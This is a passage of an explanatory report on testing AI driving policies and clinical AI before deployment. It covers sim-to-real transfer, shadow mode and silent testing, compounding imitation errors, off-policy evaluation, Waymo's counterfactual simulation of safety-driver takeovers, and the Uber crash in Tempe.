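| Road: passing a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Road: stop sign, with a pedestrian in some runs | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

It is impressive that a policy trained only in simulation can drive a real van at all. DriveVLM-RL did far better on the road than in simulation because the road tasks were deliberately much simpler than the simulated ones, which covered 3,000 metres of dense traffic with traffic lights. The table therefore does not show the rate at which success in simulation carries over to the road.

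The comparison between the two policies is more worrying for a developer who relies on simulation. They looked almost equally good in the simulator, where VLM-RL had one fewer collision. On the road, the safety driver had to intervene in 16 of VLM-RL's 20 runs at the stop sign, against 4 of DriveVLM-RL's. The simulated results contained one clue that a gate counting only collisions would have missed. VLM-RL's average collision speed was 5.8 km/h and DriveVLM-RL's was 1.5 km/h, although both figures varied a lot between runs.

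The van also drove very slowly. A safety layer capped its speed at 15 km/h (about 9 mph), though the policy could ask for up to 35. The researchers' own formula explains why this matters. If the van's path curves more or less than the policy intended, by at most ε, then over a time T at speed v the van can drift sideways by up to

v² × T² × ε / 2

The possible drift at 35 km/h is 5.4 times as large as at 15 km/h for the same error and time. The safety layer could also trigger an emergency stop, so the successes can't be credited to the policy alone. All the trials took place on one day, and Huang and colleagues present them as a proof of concept.

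*Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reported a transfer that is easier to interpret, because the simulated and real tasks were the same. An AI agent used video to rebuild 18 real robot workspaces in a simulator. A second agent wrote a program for each task, such as stacking bowls, and improved it in simulation before running it on a real robot arm. Ten of the 18 tasks succeeded in simulation, and eight of those ten also succeeded on the robot.

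The researchers report this as 80%, but the robot completed only 44% of all the tasks. Eight out of ten is also a small sample, compatible with a long-run transfer rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The agent could look again, retry or change its approach while the robot was working, which a policy that has a tenth of a second to brake can't do. The result is therefore evidence about a system that corrects itself.

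### What changed when simulated pilots flew a real aircraft

DeKort recommends the aerospace industry's approach, and aerospace is a good test of it. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that DARPA, the American military's research agency, used to test AI pilots trained in simulation. Before live flight, Shield AI, one of the developers, required the AI to win more than 90% of its simulated attacks and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive fights, according to the company's *Autonomy for the World*. The AI also had to pass tests with real aircraft hardware.

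The first flights took place in December 2022. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Shield AI describes one of these differences: test pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its approach speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers built this limit into the training, and precision and safety improved at the next test events. The flaw had passed demanding checks before flight, and may have come from an error in the simulator or from a scoring system that rewarded kills more than a controlled approach.

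Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. Neither account separates changes that corrected for differences from the simulator from those that added new abilities. The team moved from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks during those flights, so some of the new code was probably for harder tasks. The total is therefore an upper limit on the corrections, and may be far above the actual number.

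The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, so simulation had prepared it well enough to fly safely under supervision, but the flights were still necessary. An official on a related Air Force programme told the Air Force Research Laboratory that flying the AI was critical for checking how live flight differed from the simulator.

Later projects have also used flights to improve the simulator. In a missile-evasion project, engineers recreated the AI's flight behaviour in simulation and tested corrections within hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*. The company says more than 100 test points showed "robust sim-to-real transfer". But The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the team retrained the AI between flights. If it did, the later results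 partly reflect lessons from the earlier flights. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced 27 intercepts of a live target in eight flights, this time with an AI that relied on a real sensor.

### How accurate a simulator has to be

Supporters of simulation can fairly reply that, despite all these mismatches, a simulator only needs to be right about whatever decides if the policy passes the gate. Daza and colleagues likewise hold that the gap only has to be small enough for the task. In Agentic RSR, for example, depths in the reconstructed scenes were off by an average of 8 centimetres, which would ruin a program that reached for memorised positions. But the robot located the objects again with its own camera, so the simulator mainly had to be right about things like grasping and contact, which are what the researchers checked.

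The margin a gate requires has to be larger than the simulator's error in the same quantity. In the braking example, suppose the car is travelling at 25 mph and its real brakes can slow it by 7 m/s², but the simulator uses 7.7. The simulated car stops in 8.1 metres and the real one needs 8.9. If the gate only requires the car to stop before it reaches the pedestrian, a policy that stops half a metre short in simulation will pass and then hit a real person. Requiring a gap of at least 2 metres in simulation prevents this, because the error is only 0.8 metres.

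This makes simulation trustworthy when engineers know which factors matter and can measure the error. It helps less when an important factor is still unknown, as reflective clothing probably was before the IIHS experiment.

Measuring the rate of false passes would settle the dispute for a given gate. This rate is the share of scenarios passed in simulation that the same software fails in reality. Engineers would need to choose the scenarios in advance, leave out any they had used to tune the simulator, and include plenty that the policy only just passed. They would also need to count emergencies separately from ordinary driving. If 300 matched emergencies produced no false passes, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate for emergencies of that kind was below 1%.

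Agentic RSR comes closest to measuring this, with two false passes out of ten. Waabi's realism score and the X-62A reports don't measure it. For cars, engineers could run many of the tests on a track with dummies and soft targets, but not a head-on crash with a drunk driver. For that crash, they can check the brakes on a track, the sensors against a dummy and the drunk driver's behaviour against crash records, but they have to trust the simulator to combine them correctly.

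## The case for shadow mode, and whether it shows what a policy would do in charge

Shadow mode can expose a policy to factors that nobody thought to put in a simulator. Tesla made a version of this argument in a letter to the California DMV, which Automotive Testing Technology International reported in February 2018. Hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running self-driving features in shadow mode while their owners drove. Tesla said this gave it billions of miles of real-world driving data from a wide variety of roads, and let it develop its system more efficiently than it could with a limited number of autonomous test cars in limited locations.

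A billion miles of driving data is hard to get any other way. That is 20,000 times the 50,000 miles that California now requires with a safety driver, and about 50 times what Waymo's automated cars had driven by September 2020. If people have a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles, a billion miles of ordinary driving will include about ten fatal crashes, and probably many more near misses.

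Tesla's figure of "billions of miles" counts miles that supplied data of some kind, not miles driven with one version of one policy in shadow mode. Tesla also reported no disengagements in California for 2017, because it tested no cars in autonomous mode on the state's public roads that year. The data did not make the later stages quick. In October 2026, Tesla was aiming for unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the second quarter of 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

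### How shadow mode works in a car

The car's computer sends the same sensor data to the new policy and to whatever system is already helping the driver. Tesla compared the new policy's commands with those of its existing Autopilot system and with what the drivers did.

A car produces too much data to upload all of it, so engineers define triggers, conditions that make the car save a recording. A trigger might fire whenever the policy calls for much harder braking than the driver applies. The most useful seconds come before the trigger fires, so the car keeps recent data in a ring buffer, a block of memory that continually overwrites its oldest contents. When the trigger fires, the software copies the buffer and later sends the copy to the developer wirelessly.

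The triggers determine which faults the engineers learn about. If the car saves data only when the driver and the policy disagree, it will save nothing when both overlook a cyclist. Engineers can add other triggers, such as a sudden swerve or an impact, but a cyclist who gets out of the way in time may set off none of them.

### Silent testing: letting a virtual car drive on

A recorded disagreement shows that the policy would have acted differently, but not what would have happened next. Engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation, or silent testing, to try to fill this gap. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) describes how a virtual car receives real sensor data and follows the new policy while a person or an older automated system drives the real car.

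The two cars start in the same place and separate as soon as their actions differ. From then on, the real sensor readings are wrong for the virtual car. If the real car is 20 metres from a pedestrian and the virtual car has travelled 5 metres further, the software has to place the pedestrian 15 metres ahead of the virtual car. Wang uses a coordinate transformation to do this. He also limits each virtual car's lifetime, after which a new one starts from the real car's position, and uses a criticality index to decide which situations are dangerous enough to record.

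Silent testing could show whether the delay matters in the late-braking case from the first section, without an engineer having to work it out. In that case, the driver brakes gently from 25 metres away and the policy brakes hard only at 8 metres. The virtual car would carry on at 25 mph for about 1.5 seconds, brake for another 1.1 and hit the pedestrian at 8 mph. But the virtual car would have to last at least 2.6 seconds, because one that lasted only 2 seconds would disappear before the collision.

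A longer lifetime has drawbacks. The recorded pedestrian, like those in *DriveE2E*, cannot jump back from the virtual car. The sensors also recorded only what was visible from the real car's position. If the virtual car has moved ahead and passed a parked van, it should be able to see a child whom the van hid from the real sensors, but the recording does not show the child. The further apart the two cars get, the more the test depends on assumptions, as ordinary simulation does.

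*Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) proposes running the method in customers' cars and demonstrates it on two simulated cases and one real one, in which it found critical situations. Three cases show that the method can work, but they are too few to estimate what share of dangerous faults it would find.

### What shadow mode catches

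Shadow mode is a good way to find perception errors, because engineers can check them with hindsight. If the policy classified a shape 40 metres away as a shadow, and the camera clearly shows at 10 metres that it is a dog, the earlier classification was wrong, whoever was driving. With enough cars, engineers can measure how often such errors happen in rain, at dusk or on a particular street.

Shadow mode also reveals delays and software crashes on customers' hardware. A program that crashes once every 10,000 hours will probably pass a laboratory test, but in a million hours of customers' driving it will crash about 100 times, without endangering anyone. The policy's timing may still change when it takes over, for instance if it shared a processor with the incumbent in shadow mode.

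Shadow mode quickly exposes disagreements in common situations. If the policy would drive through one red light in every 1,000, a large fleet will produce hundreds of examples within a day or so. But a disagreement is not always an error. A driver may overtake a parked lorry where the policy would have waited, and both choices may be safe. The size of a disagreement is also a poor guide to the danger. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) points out that a plan to merge left and a plan to merge right can differ from the recorded path by the same amount, even though one is safe and the other hits a car in the next lane.

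### Why it misses faults of control

Suppose a policy always steers the car 1° too far to the left. The shadow log would show a tiny disagreement with the driver in every frame. If the policy were in charge at 25 mph, the car would drift sideways by about 20 centimetres every second and be a metre out of position after five seconds. A good policy would correct the drift. Whether this one would depends on how it responds to a view of the road from half a metre or a metre off the proper line, which the log doesn't contain because the driver never put the car there.

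A delay can be just as misleading. If a policy's steering commands come half a second late, the log shows a slightly delayed copy of the driver's steering. If the policy were driving, it would correct each drift too late and overshoot, so the car could weave from side to side.

Policies that learn by imitating people are especially prone to such faults. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that these policies learn how an expert responds to situations that the expert's own driving caused. A shadow-mode test with another good driver at the wheel leaves out the same off-course situations as the training did.

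#### How fast errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell worked out how much harm this can do, in a result that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in a situation the expert reached. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then

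J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

If the policy's mistakes had no effect on later situations, the extra cost would be at most εT. The square makes an enormous difference. Take ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second:

- without compounding, εT = 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1
- with compounding, εT² = 0.0001 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 100

With a mistake rate of about 1 in 10,000 steps, the policy will make a first mistake in roughly a tenth of its 1,000-step drives. That mistake can take the car into an unfamiliar situation, where the policy may choose wrongly at every remaining step. The bound allows for up to 1,000 bad steps in each of those drives, or an average of up to 100 per drive across all drives.

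The true figure will be lower than 100, since a mistake halfway through a drive can spoil only the second half. But compounding can still produce many mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each of its own outputs as the next input. With the same ε and T, the example's formula gives about 47 expected mistakes, still hundreds of times more than 0.1.

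To the extent that the driver is an expert, shadow mode measures ε, the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert. A policy that agrees with the driver 99.99% of the time in the log might therefore almost never get into trouble once it is in charge, or it might go badly wrong in one drive out of ten.

Defenders of shadow mode can reply that roads are usually more forgiving than this worst case, and Ross and colleagues give a tighter bound for such conditions. If a single wrong action can add at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uεT. Here, unlike before, ε is the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and shadow mode never reaches them. On a wide, straight road an expert can undo a small steering error within a few steps, so u might be 5. With the same numbers for ε and T as in the example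 above, the bound would be 0.5 instead of 100.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The policy drives, an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and engineers add those answers to the training data and retrain the policy. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. This requires the policy to be in control at least part of the time, either in a simulator or under supervision.

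Developers can also create some off-centre situations without giving up control. Tampuu and colleagues describe shifting and rotating recorded camera images as if the car had drifted, and mounting extra cameras that point to the left and right. They also describe disturbing the expert's steering so that the expert has to recover, but warn that this may be too dangerous on a real road.

### Can statistics fill in what the incumbent never did?

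Statisticians have methods for estimating how well a new policy would do from records of an old one, known as off-policy evaluation. The simplest is importance weighting. Each recorded outcome counts for more if the new policy is more likely than the incumbent to take the recorded action, and for less if it is less likely:

weight = probability that the new policy takes the action ÷ probability that the incumbent takes it

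An invented example shows how this works. An older braking system chooses at random, braking gently in 90% of encounters with pedestrians and hard in 10%. Over 1,000 encounters, the 900 gentle stops include 27 near misses and the 100 hard stops include 1. The new policy would brake hard half of the time. Each gentle stop gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 0.56, and each hard stop gets 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. The estimated rate of near misses is

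(27 × 0.56 + 1 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 2%

The answer of 2% is correct because the rate was 3% for gentle stops and 1% for hard stops, and the new policy uses each half of the time. We can calculate this without letting the new policy brake.

Now suppose the old system never brakes hard, and its 1,000 gentle stops include 30 near misses. Each stop gets a weight of 0.5, so the estimated near-miss rate is 1.5%. This leaves out the half of encounters in which the new policy would brake hard, which amounts to assuming that hard braking never leads to a near miss. The true rate could be anything from 1.5% to 51.5%. A policy that always braked hard would get an estimate of zero near misses without any evidence. This is a serious weakness for testing new policies, because developers most need to know about the cases in which a policy does something the old system never would.

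Long sequences make the estimate unreliable even when the incumbent occasionally takes every action, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. If the new policy always makes the same choice in a given situation, and the incumbent makes that choice 90% of the time, only about one recorded drive in 38,000 will match the new policy for 100 decisions in a row. The estimate would then depend on that one drive. Aich and colleagues note that off-policy evaluation is known to have high variance in complex settings, and that researchers have yet to adapt it to environments as complex as the CARLA driving simulator.

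The method also needs the probability that the incumbent would take each action, which nobody knows exactly for a human driver. It suits hospitals better, because doctors often treat similar patients differently, so the records may contain both options. *AI as an intervention*, an article on clinical AI, recommends causal off-policy evaluation and silent trials, the medical name for shadow mode, as complementary tests before any experiment on patients.

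### Evidence from driving models

Researchers can find out how well open-loop scores predict driving by testing many models in both open and closed loop. The closed-loop tests nearly always take place in a simulator, so these studies have some of the problems of simulation.

#### Weak correlations

In an early study of this kind, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, measured how closely each one matched an expert's steering on recorded drives, and then had it attempt 25 trips. The correlation between squared steering error and the share of successful trips had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. This figure excludes the worse half of the models, which tends to weaken a correlation, but a developer choosing among good candidates faces a similarly narrow range.

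Two of the driving models tested made errors of similar size on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A single bad turn can cause a crash while barely changing an error averaged over thousands of frames.

The correlation depended heavily on the type of recording. It rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added footage from two cameras facing 30° to the left and right. Data from drives with deliberate steering disturbances raised it to 0.54. Both changes gave the models views that the front camera would not record while an expert drove normally, which fits the explanation that ordinary recordings lack off-course situations.

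Better ways of scoring the errors seemed to help too. The best one, which counted only whether a model steered left, right or straight on, had a correlation of 0.65 with driving performance. In October 2025, Aich and colleagues tested that score on longer and harder routes, using 82 variants of a more modern network and a measure of driving that also penalised collisions and other infractions. The correlation was only 0.22. A scoring method that predicts driving well in one test may therefore do badly in another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to decide whether a system can move to the next stage.

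Aich and colleagues predicted driving performance better by giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running each input through the network several times with random parts switched off and recording how much the answers varied. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with driving performance, against 0.61 for the best existing score. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they measured uncertainty by comparing the answers of several separately trained networks instead. Engineers could calculate the weighted error from a shadow log, since it doesn't require knowing what would have happened if the model had been driving. Tests with small robot vehicles gave broadly similar results, but on the longer outdoor routes the plain error predicted the overall driving score better than the weighted one. Even a correlation of 0.80 leaves more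 than a third of the variation in driving performance unexplained.

#### A bad result tells more than a good one

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) examined individual failures of three publicly available steering networks in more than 700 simulated scenarios. The tests took about 350 hours. Every large error in the open-loop tests corresponded to a severe safety violation when the network was steering. But the open-loop tests missed many closed-loop violations that came from small errors that accumulated.

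They then searched for conditions, such as particular roads or weather, in which the cheaper open-loop test could replace the closed-loop one. They found none in which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71%. The networks came from a 2016 competition, but the asymmetry makes sense for newer models too. A large error in shadow mode is a good reason to hold a policy back, but small errors are not enough to justify letting it drive.

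#### Turning a corner

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026). *LaWanle* examines why leading driving models that score close to human drivers on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, could not reliably turn a corner in more interactive tests. NAVSIM gives a model a recorded moment from a real drive and scores the four-second plan it produces. The newer version adds a second plan, which starts near where the human driver was four seconds later. In both versions, the model never has to deal with the results of its own plan, so NAVSIM has the same limitation as shadow mode.

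Gao and colleagues collected 269 turns from three simulators that rebuild real streets from recorded drives. On NAVSIM's turns, four leading models produced plans that succeeded 86 to 95% of the time under a strict rule. When the same models had to drive, they passed 9 to 68% of the turns under a more lenient rule.

| | NAVSIM score | Turns passed in AlpaSim | Turns passed in Odyssey | Turns passed in HUGSIM |
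|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The model with the best NAVSIM score passed the fewest turns in AlpaSim, and the model with the worst score passed the most turns in both AlpaSim and Odyssey. A developer who used NAVSIM to choose among the four models could easily have picked the wrong one.

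Part of the gap may come from the simulators. Models generally did best in the simulator their developers had used, and changing the software that turns plans into steering could halve the number of turns a model passed. But Gao and colleagues got stronger evidence about the cause by intervening in individual drives. In turns that a model normally passed, they rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. For each of the three models they tested, between a fifth and a third of these turns failed when the car was rotated in that model's weaker direction, and none failed when it was rotated the other way. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs.

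They also tried the opposite, rotating each of a model's plans slightly to cancel the car's heading error, and 36 of 71 failed turns succeeded. Only 3 succeeded when they rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction. So about half of these failures came from small errors of direction that the models didn't correct enough. A shadow log would contain few examples of these errors because a human driver would already have corrected them.

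The results were much better on straight roads. On Odyssey, WA-JEPA, DrivoR and garage passed 87 to 91% of straight stretches of the same length as the turns, because they steered back after drifting. This fits the milder bound, in which errors do little harm if the car can recover from them. A good shadow record may therefore be better evidence of how well a policy keeps to a lane on a motorway than of how well it crosses a junction.

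Gao and colleagues then trained a model designed only to keep to its lane. After training on recorded human driving, its pass rate in AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51%. Further training with DAgger, in which the model drove and the researchers labelled the situations it reached, raised the rate to 76%. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the simulator, so those examples contained information that the human recordings did not.

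Artificial deviations were a poor substitute. The researchers pushed the car off course and taught the model the way back. The model then recovered from such pushes in 23 of 27 cases, while a comparison model trained for just as long recovered in 14, but it got no better at turns where nobody had pushed it. They tried this on only one model, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that adding invented errors to a shadow log may not be enough to fill its gaps.

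### Silent trials in hospitals

In some hospital uses, errors don't compound. A program that reads an ultrasound scan doesn't change the next patient's scan, whether or not a doctor sees its answer, so its inputs in shadow mode are much the same as they would be in real use.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, they recorded its predictions on 523 kidneys while doctors, who could not see the predictions, treated the patients as usual. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Accuracy fell from 0.90 in the original test to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than a coin toss, and at the chosen threshold the model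 classified every kidney as obstructed.

The patients in the trial were younger than those in the training data, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side raised the model's accuracy only to 0.51. The main cause was the image files. The training images were processed JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the adjusted model, accuracy rose to 0.85. They retrained the model with the new data, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys. The case is strong evidence for the value of shadow mode, because the researchers discovered that a trivial difference in real inputs had made the model useless without affecting anyone's treatment.

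Even so, the model's score in the trial partly measures agreement with the doctors' decisions, because Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery for it. If the doctors operated on a child who would have recovered without surgery, a model that made the same mistake would get credit for it.

Hospitals have no agreed standard for running silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was wrong with the patients. Melissa McCradden, one of the review's researchers, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that silent trials should eventually become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

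A silent trial can also succeed without showing that the tool will be useful. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment at the University Hospital of Zurich. The model ran silently for 13 months on 5,882 appointments. Its accuracy, on the same scale as before, fell only from 0.65 to 0.61, partly because the mix of appointments had changed since training. The predictions were modestly better than chance, and the trial served as a rehearsal for the whole process.

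The hospital then used the predictions to choose whom to phone. For nine months, a member of staff called some of the patients with the highest predicted risk but not others. Of the 274 patients in the group to be phoned, 21.9% missed their appointments, against 22.0% of the 460 who were not phoned. There was no sign that the calls helped, although the study was too small to rule out a reduction of about 6 percentage points. More than 40% of the calls went unanswered. Patients who answered missed fewer appointments than those who didn't (18.4% against 26.7%), but people who answer the phone may be more likely to attend anyway.

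The silent trial could not have predicted this result, because nobody phoned the patients during it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explains that once staff act on predictions, the model becomes part of an intervention and can create feedback loops. If the calls in Zurich had worked, for example, some patients whom the model had rightly identified as unlikely to attend would have come. Those predictions would then have counted as errors, lowering the model's measured accuracy.

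## What human supervisors catch and what their presence hides

Supervised road tests put the policy in control, so they can expose the drifting and late turning that a shadow log leaves out. But safety drivers are there to stop these episodes early, and when they do, the outcome no longer depends on the policy alone.

It helps to ask separately whether a safety driver prevents harm now, and whether the record with a driver on board predicts the record without one. A very good driver prevents nearly all harm, and so leaves a record that is a poor guide to what the car would do alone. If the driver catches a share c of the failures that would otherwise end in a collision, then

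collision rate without a driver = collision rate with a driver ÷ (1 − c)

If a driver catches 90% of these failures, the car would have 10 times as many collisions without the driver. At 95% it would have 20 times as many, and at 99% it would have 100 times as many. A developer who knows only that the drivers catch "nearly everything" could misjudge the driverless car's collision rate by a factor of ten.

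### Waymo's count of prevented collisions

Waymo tried to measure what its trained operators had prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact between a Waymo car and anything else in its operating domain near Phoenix, including a pedestrian who walked into the side of a stationary car. The cars drove 6.1 million miles there with trained operators in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

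Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, including one in which another driver hit a driverless car from behind. Waymo also simulated what would have happened after each takeover if the operator had not intervened, and found 27 more contacts. Operators therefore prevented 27 of 47 contacts, or 57%. Schwall and colleagues count 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, because two of the real ones would have been somewhat worse without the operator and they list those two by their simulated outcome. Their simulated share, 62%, therefore includes two contacts that operators made less severe but did not prevent.

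With operators on board, the cars had 19 real contacts, or about one every 320,000 miles. Adding the 27 contacts the operators prevented gives one every 133,000 miles, so without operators the cars would have had about 2.4 times as many contacts as the supervised record shows.

That factor is fairly small, but the types of collision also changed.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
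| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| With a crossing or turning vehicle | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

Most of the actual contacts were other vehicles hitting Waymo's cars from behind, partly because human operators prevented other kinds of collision. An operator waiting at a red light can do little about a car coming from behind, but can brake for one that pulls out ahead. Without operators, collisions with crossing and turning vehicles would have been about as common as rear-end ones. They are also usually worse, causing about a quarter of deaths on comparable American roads, against 5% for rear-end collisions. With operators on board, only two contacts were violent enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle, and simulations of what would have happened without them added five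 more.

One type of collision appeared only in the simulations. Four times, a Waymo car was slowing to turn right with its indicator on when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time, but in the simulations, which showed what would have happened otherwise, the car turned and the two collided. Other people had made mistakes in nearly all of the 47 cases, including these four, but engineers can teach a car to expect a particular mistake once they know it keeps happening.

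The 65,000 driverless miles were too few to check the estimate. At one contact every 133,000 miles, we should expect about 0.5 contacts over that distance, so either one or none would have been unsurprising. Waymo's later driverless record is much larger and allows a far better check.

### How the simulation worked

Waymo calls its method counterfactual simulation. It has four steps:

1. Engineers give a simulated car the position, speed and acceleration that the real one had just before the takeover. They feed it the recorded sensor data and let the same version of the software drive on for a few seconds.
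2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would react, including a delay and limits on braking and swerving.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

Schwall and colleagues explain the third step with an example. A car starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind, which had no reason to brake, drives through it. A real driver behind would probably have slowed down too.

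More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since 29 did, there must have been at least 29,000 takeovers, or an average of at least one every 210 miles. The high share of harmless takeovers supports the California DMV's decision to stop collecting a raw count of disengagements.

Waymo's model gives one fixed response to each situation, while a real driver might swerve in time or might be looking at a phone. So some of the 27 contacts counted as prevented might not have happened even without a takeover, and some takeovers that seemed to prevent nothing might have prevented a crash. The second error is easier to miss because engineers use the model of human behaviour only when the car's simulated path overlaps the other driver's recorded path. If the paths don't overlap, they check no further, even though the other driver was reacting to the operator and not to the software.

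A single assumption can also determine whether a case counts as a collision. In the head-on collision, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver would not swerve, because the driver seemed impaired or exhausted. That assumption is reasonable, but a different one could remove the collision from the list.

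Waymo deliberately used the 2019 software for these simulations because engineers had since used the same takeovers to improve the software, so a newer version would have scored too well. The simulations also leave out second impacts, such as a car spinning into another lane. None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause severe injuries, but Schwall and colleagues warn that 6.1 million miles is too few to conclude how often severe crashes would happen. The models of human behaviour are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis with other assumptions.

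### The death in Tempe

Waymo's estimate depends on operators who were watching the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver in the driver's seat killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

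| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
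| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software had detected her well before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software discarded the record of her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

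Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking very suddenly, the car delayed braking while the software checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. In the Tempe case, braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the pause could have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, if we ignore the time braking force takes to build up.

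The driver was the main protection in such an emergency, and Uber had removed other safeguards. It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving. Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, suggested the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

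Uber's earlier record gave little warning of the crash. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, they had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Waymo's actual collisions followed a similar pattern. Uber's count leaves out any crashes its drivers prevented. Because the design left much of the emergency braking to those drivers, even a record with no crashes would have been weak evidence of how the software handled emergencies.

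Uber later changed the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Why attention fades

The driver in Tempe spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the road where the crash happened one lap later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

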